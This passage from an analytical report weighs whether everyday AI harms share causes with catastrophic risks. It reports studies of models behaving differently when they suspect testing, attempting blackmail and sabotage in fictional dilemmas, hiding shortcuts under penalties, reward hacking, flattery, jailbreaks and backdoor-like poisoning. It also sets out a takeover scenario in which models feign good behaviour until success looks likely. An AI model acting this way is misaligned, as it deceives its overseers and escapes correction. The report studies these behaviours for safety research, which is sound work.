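The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. More reassuringly, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was harmful or outside its task. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

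Of the four causes, insecure software is the clearest example of one where everyday measures also protect against something worse. The maintainer's habit of checking code from strangers works against human criminals as well as AI agents. But the incident was an attempted attack on a small software project, which is far smaller in scale than a national power cut. It also doesn't show that places with more everyday fraud are at greater risk of attacks by agents.

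### Commercial and national haste

Companies that compete to release models first may find fewer of the models' faults. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users looks like an example. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

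The episode shows that OpenAI overruled a warning, but not that it did so because of a deadline. OpenAI says it trusted the favourable test results too much, so another month of the same tests might have led to the same decision.

In a second case, Google did not publish a safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model until weeks after the release, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI accuses the company of breaking promises it made to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But a late report can describe tests that the company finished on time. Neither case shows that release pressure made a company cut its testing short.

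The speed of AI progress can cause problems even for people with no commercial motive. AISI had judged that giving agents internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

Haste is a shared cause only if it also weakens the checks against catastrophe, which it may not do. Suppose a company has to cut three days from a ten-day testing schedule. If it drops the tests for flattery and keeps those for help with biological weapons, users will get more flattery while the risk from weapons stays the same. OpenAI's rules in 2025 could have had this effect. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while the company used tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress.

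That division is less reassuring about a takeover, because deception by the model could be central to one. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would now treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. An everyday harm therefore prompted a measure that could also reduce a catastrophic risk, if the company sticks to it when a competitor is about to release something better.

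Rivalry between countries could cause a catastrophe with hardly any warning from everyday harms such as scams or bad advice. Christiano argues that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, as Patel summarises his view, China could steal a superintelligent system while AI was improving very rapidly. American companies could not then slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

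### Over-reliance on AI output

Lawyers have filed precedents invented by AI systems without checking them, and scientists have published invented references in the same way. A doctor could likewise accept an AI system's mistaken report that a scan is clear. In each case, a person could stop the error but doesn't. The same failure could be catastrophic if a military officer accepted an AI system's false warning of a nuclear attack.

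The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel is a disputed case between these extremes. Newsweek (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

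Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June).

The explanations in the press could all be true, but they support different conclusions. If an old record listed the school as a military building, officers without AI might have made the same mistake. If commanders ignored a warning, the fault may lie in how they handled warnings. Over-reliance on AI would be the main cause only if people would probably have noticed the error had they not trusted the system. Nobody outside the investigation can check this until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

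To judge whether people seriously checked the targets, we would need to know how long they spent on each decision and how often they rejected the system's proposals. We can't work that out from the pace of the strikes either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 teams worked in parallel, each would have had nearly two and a half hours per target.

Minab doesn't yet prove that over-reliance on AI leads to mass death. The link from everyday errors to catastrophe rests mostly on the idea that people under pressure check AI output less, both in offices and in command centres. That is plausible, but armed forces can require several independent confirmations before an irreversible act, and a busy law firm usually doesn't.

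Making AI more accurate could let more errors through, because people tend to check a reliable system less. In an invented example, a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and its users catch 90 per cent of them, so five get through. A better system makes only 10 errors, but its users have grown used to accepting its answers and catch only 20 per cent, so eight get through. As with the levee effect, a visible improvement may encourage people to drop a protection they still need.

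### Whether fixing the harm fixes the cause

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop misbehaving. They tested it in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They tried the obvious method of training it on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. They also tried examples in which the AI explained its values, and ordinary chats in which it advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

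| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, and used about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also carried over better to other situations. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best in an audit of general behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than only showing examples of it.

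This result suggests that training on the visible problem is risky as well as ineffective. If a developer trains a model on the test used to detect a problem, the developer can no longer rely on that test to reveal it, and most of the danger may remain, as with the pumps in Dhaka. However, the experiments used older models and fictional dilemmas, so they don't establish that teaching a much more capable system the reasons for good behaviour would prevent it from misbehaving.

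*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the problem remained but appeared only in certain settings. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, so the harmless recipes seemed to have diluted the effect of the poisonous ones. Its suggestions were also fine when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

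A more thorough clean-up had the same result. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, then trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled a coding task, although less often than before the clean-up. A developer that asked only ordinary questions would have concluded that the problem was gone.

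Penalties can also hide a problem. Google (2026) found in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that penalising visible shortcuts made unmentioned ones more common.

Fixing one harm can also make another worse, even when both seem to come from the same kind of training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods that train a model to give consistent answers reliably reduced reward hacking and increased flattery. The paper suggests that reward hacking is easy to disrupt because it takes many forms, while flattery follows one stable pattern of praise and agreement that the training reinforces. If one can fall while the other rises, a fall in either is weak evidence that developers have dealt with a cause they share.

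The other causes also call for measures that do more than remedy the visible harm. A bank can reduce fraud victims' losses by refunding them, but repairing its software may also keep out a more dangerous attacker. Correcting an invented precedent does not prevent another in the next filing, but a rule requiring someone to look up every cited case might. That rule would protect only the courts, and the armed forces would need their own.

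No known remedy for score-seeking clearly addresses the cause. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. Developers could at least check whether a fix has changed more than the symptom by repeating the promise-breaking experiment on a model before and after retraining it to flatter less. If the model stopped flattering but still broke its promises whenever it believed that the grader would reward it for doing so, the retraining would have removed the everyday harm but not its cause.

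## Everyday and catastrophic AI risks that have separate causes

Some everyday AI harms have no catastrophic version, and some AI catastrophes could happen without smaller versions occurring first. In these cases, preventing everyday harms would do little to prevent a catastrophe, unless those harms were weakening society's defences.

### Harms without a catastrophic counterpart

Sexual deepfakes are fake pornographic pictures made by running ordinary photographs of real people through an image model. They get made because some models will produce sexual images of real people and some users want to humiliate the victim or make money. Developers can train their models to refuse, websites can remove the pictures quickly and police can prosecute the people who make them. These measures would not make it harder to design a pathogen. It is also hard to say what a catastrophic sexual deepfake would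 be, since the harm from a million of them would be the sum of the harms to a million victims.

Copyright disputes arise because companies trained models on books, pictures and songs without asking the people who made them, when it was unclear whether the law required permission. Licences, payments or court rulings could settle these disputes. But a developer that paid for every book would end up with much the same model, which could help an attacker just as much. Leaving virology papers out of the training text might make a model less dangerous, but those papers have no special status under copyright law, and their publishers might agree to license them.

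A hiring system may mark down applicants from one part of town because it learned from the past decisions of managers who rarely hired anyone from there. An auditor can find the bias by comparing how often the system selects equally qualified people from different areas. The company can then remove addresses and any data that stands in for them, and retrain the system.

Some experts on these harms also doubt that they lead to catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts how severe the harm from 24 AI risks could be over five years. One expert on discrimination put 70 per cent on "substantial" harm, 30 per cent on "severe" and nothing on "catastrophic". Another thought toxic content was unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless something else went wrong too, such as a widespread collapse of institutions.

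A third expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* wrote that governments already use AI to discriminate on purpose, giving discrimination against the Uyghurs as an example and listing immigration and military targeting among the decisions affected. A biased targeting system could kill many people. But auditing a hiring tool wouldn't reveal the targeting system's bias, and no audit would stop an army that intends to discriminate.

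### Weak accountability

Deepfakes, biased hiring and help with biological weapons may still share a cause further back, since all three could persist partly because companies don't have to answer for the harm their systems do. The experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and developers and governments as the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power have a similar gap between who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to close it. For AI, these are new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Peter Slattery, one of the study's co-authors, calls competition between developers "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (Burnham, *These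 are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

This is probably true, but nobody can act on it without deciding who is responsible for what, and the experts disagreed about that even for bias. One compared developers to knife makers, who can't prevent knife crime without making useless knives, and wanted to hold the people who use AI systems more responsible. Another thought cloud computing companies bore a lot of the responsibility, because many developers just turn on the bias detection these companies supply and trust it to work.

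A remedy for weak accountability can also work for small harms and fail for large ones. Suppose courts make an AI company pay $1 million for every death its model causes. A company worth $500 billion would lose everything at 500,000 deaths, and would lose no more if 10 million people died. Damages therefore give it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Governments would need rules that apply before a company releases a model, such as mandatory safety tests.

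A regulator that could inspect models and delay their release might deal with both kinds of risk, but it would need employment lawyers to check hiring tools and virologists to check whether models could help people make biological weapons. If the government paid for only the lawyers, hiring would become fairer and the risk of a pandemic would stay the same. Weak accountability is a good reason to set up such a regulator, but it gives little reason to expect that action against deepfakes would prevent a pandemic.

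### An engineered pathogen

A small group trying to build a dangerous virus might use an AI model as its adviser. If the group fails in the laboratory, probably nobody outside will notice, but if it succeeds, it may start a pandemic. A small outbreak might die out and alert everyone before a pandemic, but there is no reason to count on that.

There is no record of small attacks, so researchers have to measure directly how much AI helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. They received training only in safety and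 in how to use AI models.

About half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The study mainly measured how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
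|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI valued its help less over the weeks. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors.

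However, only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. There were signs of a modest benefit earlier in the work, where a larger share of the AI group got through at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a pooled analysis done afterwards, success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

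Those gains at intermediate steps matter more than they may seem to. Say that making and spreading a pathogen takes four steps, and that a group has a 10 per cent chance of managing each one. If AI raises the chance to 50 per cent at three of the steps, the group's overall chance changes from

$$0.1^4 = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \quad \text{to} \quad 0.5^3 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{80}.$$

The risk from each attempt is now 125 times as high. But if ten groups tried, there would still be an 88 per cent chance that all of them failed, in which case the public would see no change. These numbers are invented, and the increases are far larger than the gains in the trial. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a group that is good at one is probably good at the others.

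Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions than most of their participants could. The models in the study are also old now. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which covers existing weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

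These judgements are less reassuring than the trial, but a company can treat a model as dangerous without knowing how many more people would succeed with its help. Repeating the trial with current models would measure that better than another threshold would.

The absence of attacks so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 95 per cent chance of five years without one. If it were 0.1 per cent a year, that chance would be 99.5 per cent. After five years without an attack, we could therefore barely tell these two risks apart. Changes in fraud are easier to detect, because a bank that suffers 1,000 frauds a year will soon notice if the number doubles.

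Ordinary misuse of chatbots may still give some warning. People often find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. If users can regularly get a model to explain how to make illegal drugs, its safeguards against helping with a pathogen may be weak too. In section 4's terms, a jailbreak is a near miss in which a relevant barrier fails. But a developer may add extra filters for dangerous biology, so a jailbreak that works for drugs may fail there. Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't remove the model's knowledge, which people could still get at with another jailbreak.

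Ordinary infectious disease is in some ways the closest everyday counterpart of an engineered pandemic. Faster vaccine production and spare hospital beds would help against a virus whether or not AI helped make it. Fewer deepfakes or voice-cloning scams would help only indirectly, for example if people became more willing to believe health warnings.

### A takeover by a far more capable system

Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from a system with abilities that no deployed model has. Such a system would have to outwit its developer, and probably governments and armies too. Records of everyday harm are of little help in predicting when one will exist, because they describe what weaker models do.

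The dangerous system might not be available to the public. A company could use it internally for months, perhaps for research, before deciding whether to release it. One of the experts in the survey suspected that companies might already have systems with their own goals on private servers, and doubted that the companies would release them. Everyday harms come almost entirely from models that people outside the company can use. If a takeover began inside the company, the public record of harms might be unremarkable until it started.

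A system that wanted power would also have reason to wait. For example, four generations of a model might each be willing to attempt a takeover only if it were more likely than not to succeed. If their chances of success were 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent, the first three would behave well, which would look like evidence of safety. The fourth would make the attempt, although its underlying tendency was the same as theirs.

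Greater social resilience might not help much once the attempt began, just as vulnerability mattered less in the strongest cyclones (section 2). Protection against a system far more capable than today's depends mostly on keeping it under control or stopping anyone from building it.

The best reply is that weaker models already show early forms of the behaviour, so a takeover might have smaller versions after all. Models exploit their grading in training (reward hacking), and in tests some have resorted to blackmail or attacked a stranger's software project, as section 7 described. One of the survey's experts expected misaligned agents to cause billions of dollars of losses without a catastrophe. Other experts doubted that current AI has goals of its own.

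This reply is a convincing reason to study weaker models, because researchers can examine their misbehaviour while mistakes are still tolerable. It is a much weaker reason to work on everyday harms in general, because most of the examples come from tests rather than user complaints, and a campaign against biased hiring or deepfakes wouldn't have found them.

### What 272 experts expected

The expert survey seems to contradict the idea of separate causes, because the experts gave some familiar harms a substantial chance of becoming catastrophic. They estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes between late 2025 and late 2030 if governments and organisations took no further measures specific to AI. The 18 include false information, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm from data centres and hardware.

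The table shows the average estimates for seven of the risks, with and without "pragmatic" measures, the survey's term for cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The 17 per cent figure for environmental harm and the lower figure for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

| Risk | No further measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
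| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

For inequality and unemployment, the experts put the chance at 11 per cent even with these measures.

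The survey uses "catastrophic" much more broadly than this report has so far, where it meant mass death or the collapse of major institutions. In the survey, a catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or a world in which people could no longer tell what was true. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the survey, told experts to use the highest level that applied, so a risk that caused more than $100 billion in losses would be catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

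Small losses could also add up to $100 billion over five years. The expert who wrote about deliberate discrimination thought that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI bias below $20 billion a year, a rate that would reach the threshold in five years. Another expert, quoted by PPC Land, calculated the harm to 200 graphic designers who each lose a year's work at $50,000. At that salary, 2 million people losing a year's pay would cost $100 billion. Losses on that scale would be serious, but they wouldn't by themselves make a pandemic or a takeover any more likely.

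The published averages don't show which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss, and that outcomes placed at the same level might not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 12.8 per cent for false information might mostly reflect financial loss, damage to democracy or deaths, so it can't show that chatbots' everyday mistakes lead to mass death.

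The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. The method can clear up misunderstandings, reduce the influence of reputation and reveal where disagreement remains. It can show what a group of experts believes after comparing reasons, but not how often something will happen.

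The experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, which an average can hide. If 80 experts say 1 per cent and 20 say 50 per cent, the average is 10.8 per cent, a figure none of them believes. Each expert also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which may have raised the estimates if people specialise in what worries them. Only 34 of the 272 claimed expertise in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Forecasters in tournaments gave figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but one tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, so the results are hard to compare.

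Nor do the 18 estimates add up to an overall risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

If all 18 categories described the same event, the combined figure would be 10 per cent. The survey did not collect a combined figure, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against calculating one because the categories overlap and may affect one another.

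When the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, they picked weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8 per cent. The paper contradicts PPC Land's report that fraud, an everyday harm, came top.

### Where the risks overlap

Two AI risks can overlap in one respect and differ in another, so the table compares eight risks by what does the damage (hazard), who is within its reach (exposure) and what makes them easy to harm (vulnerability). The last column is a judgement about how far the everyday and catastrophic risks overlap, based on the evidence in this section and the previous one.

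| Risk | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Fake sexual images | Anyone with a photograph online | Slow removal, weak legal protection | Low |
| Copyright disputes | Training on work without permission | Writers, artists and musicians | Unclear law, little bargaining power | Very low |
| Biased hiring | Unfair rejection | Job applicants | No explanation or appeal | Low, though bias in military targeting could kill many people |
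| Voice-cloning fraud | A deceptive call | Anyone with a telephone | Trust in a familiar voice | Moderate, because deception can also open the way to a serious cyberattack |
| Attack on a power grid | Intrusion by people or AI agents | Everyone who depends on the supply | Insecure software, no manual backup | High with everyday cybercrime, low with fraud that only tricks people |
| Over-reliance on AI in war | An unchecked error | Civilians and soldiers | Time pressure, too few independent checks | Moderate, because offices and armies need different rules |
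| Engineered pathogen | Deliberate release of a virus | Possibly everyone | No immunity, slow vaccine production | Low with most AI harms, moderate with jailbreaks, high with natural epidemics |
| AI takeover | A very capable system seeking control | Everyone, once it exists | May make little difference | Moderate with reward hacking, low with most other everyday harms |

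## Whether work on present harms diverts effort from catastrophic risk

Most everyday AI harms overlap only partly with the risks that could cause a catastrophe (section 8), so preventing them usually does little to prevent one. The work could make a catastrophe more likely if it took money, staff or political support that would otherwise have gone to reducing the larger risk. Critics of catastrophe warnings make the opposite complaint, that fear of a future disaster draws effort away from helping people whom AI is harming now.

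A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes a milder criticism in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need governing.

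Part of the complaint is about justice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the critics' worry that fairness for marginalised people will have to wait until a speculative danger is dealt with.

The reverse claim is that work on present harms takes effort away from preventing a catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues made a version of this claim about disasters in general, arguing that ordinary risk assessments favour frequent events, so governments neglect the hazards most likely to escalate. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, set out the reasoning for AI without endorsing it. If today's problems have no lasting consequences, or if much larger changes outweigh them, someone who cares mainly about the long term has little reason to work on them. Stix and Maas reply that today's problems can make society more vulnerable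 later, but the research reviewed in section 6 offers little direct evidence for this erosion claim.

Other researchers reject the choice between present harms and catastrophic risk. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some actions address both. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call it a mistake to see the two as disconnected, because research directions and policies chosen now could affect what happens much later. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* questions whether the near-term and long-term labels describe researchers' real differences well. All three are probably right that some work serves both purposes, but how much work does so is a separate question. For example, a security update can protect against two kinds of attacker, but that doesn't mean a bias audit would help against a pandemic.

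Evidence about readers' worries doesn't settle whether work on present harms diverts staff, money or political support from work on catastrophic risk. A newspaper reader can worry about both fraud and extinction, but an engineer who works on one has less time for the other, and a parliament may have time for only one AI bill a year.

### Concern about present harms

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

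Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how serious they would be.

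If catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the ratings changed. Its last column is corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
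| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment could have missed a small distraction, but its published figures are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales. The headlines did raise participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

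These results contradict the critics of catastrophe warnings, at least about individual concern. Hoes and Gilardi don't report a test of the reverse claim, that news about present harms makes people less worried about a catastrophe. Their published data would allow such a test, because one group read only about present harms.

The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Reading five headlines is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage, and participants did not have to make trade-offs. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is about right that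 the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Ratings also let experts mark every risk as a high concern. The expert survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* forced more of a choice by asking for each expert's top three concerns. After weapons and cyberattacks, they most often chose the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 per cent each). Even with only three choices, the experts as a group did not settle on one kind of risk. The percentages don't show whether individual experts chose both kinds or whether each camp chose only its own.

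### Attention during other crises

Research on how worries compete goes back further for climate change than for AI. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can worry only so much, so worry about a new threat displaces worry about an old one. Covid was a good test because it was large and sudden.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, and three of these did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Fifty-five per cent thought climate change was the bigger future threat to the world as a whole, and 33 per cent chose Covid.

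People in Britain tweeted less about climate change during the pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of British tweets with a known location in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Tweets that mentioned "covid" made up only 1.5 per cent of the total, so the extra tweets about the pandemic can't explain the drop. But there were large climate protests in the earlier year, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal.

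In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose in the United States, Italy and China, but worry about climate change did not fall. They conclude that attention may be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is.

A Twitter analysis by Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh fits less well with the other evidence. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* reports that they found fewer climate tweets when Covid cases increased, and less fear and anger in the climate tweets that remained. People may have been less worried about climate change, or the most worried people may have been busy tweeting about Covid. The British survey avoids the second problem by following the same individuals.

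*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) found a link in the opposite direction in a telephone survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine during the second year of the full-scale war. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those whom the war had affected least. Some people may worry more about everything, and without a survey from before the war, nobody can tell whether the war increased respondents' concern. The question also asked about weather in the next three years, which is not a remote threat.

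Public support for a policy matters more to whether it is adopted than public worry about the risk. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite survey experiments by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. If the same is true of AI risks, hearing about deepfakes might leave a voter just as worried about an AI takeover but less willing to spend money on preventing it.

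But Covid and climate change are separate subjects, while deepfakes and AI takeover both involve AI, so readers who become interested in one may go on to read about the other. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment is consistent with this, since catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harm. News space is limited, though, so the two topics could still compete for coverage even if interest in one doesn't reduce readers' interest in the other.

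### Money and skilled staff

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered media attention, funding and talent separately, and found that the two kinds of work conflicted only over media attention. She thought coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist that she would have been happy for journalists to write only about today's systems.

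Krakovna argued that the main donors to work on advanced AI, such as the Open Philanthropy Project and Elon Musk, cared specifically about that problem and were unlikely to fund work that didn't carry over to more advanced systems. She concluded that their money was not coming out of budgets for studying bias, and described the two areas as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

Her account is almost nine years old and gives no dollar amounts. It is also about donors, who can each choose their own cause, whereas managers of a company's safety team or a government agency have to divide one budget. Two causes can also compete for money while funding for both is growing. For example, a new donor choosing between a laboratory that studies bias and one that studies deception by AI systems can't give the same dollar to both.

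Roytburg and Miller searched more than 102,000 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work on safety or ethics. They used lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6 per cent matched only safety terms, 45.9 per cent only ethics terms and 9.5 per cent both. By this count, neither field has crowded the other out. But the number of papers is a rough guide to staff effort, since one paper may take a student a month and another a team a year. The count also leaves out preprints and company reports, where a good deal of research on advanced models appears.

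Roytburg and Miller also report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The separate figures were lower, at 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. All three can be right, because a collaboration across the divide counts once in the total but once against each field. For example, 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them would give

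$$\frac{100}{136} \approx 73.5\%, \quad \frac{77}{113} \approx 68\%, \quad \frac{177}{213} \approx 83.1\%.$$

This arithmetic allows for only two groups, yet 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had work that matched both lists of terms. The calculation apparently omits these authors or assigns each of them to one field, so the 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates how sharp the divide is.

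If the two fields consist of different people, a grant for research on bias will rarely draw anyone away from research on deceptive AI. Krakovna expected this, since people who care most about social justice would tend to choose bias anyway. The choice is real for authors who work across both fields and for students who have not yet picked a subject. Co-authorship records can't show what any of them would have done under different funding. Researchers could investigate this by checking what applicants to a large new grant programme had worked on before.

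### Political support

Stix and Maas think that researchers on present harms and researchers on catastrophic risk lose influence when they treat policymakers' attention as zero-sum. If the two groups quarrel in public, politicians may start to see them as rival lobbies and listen to neither.

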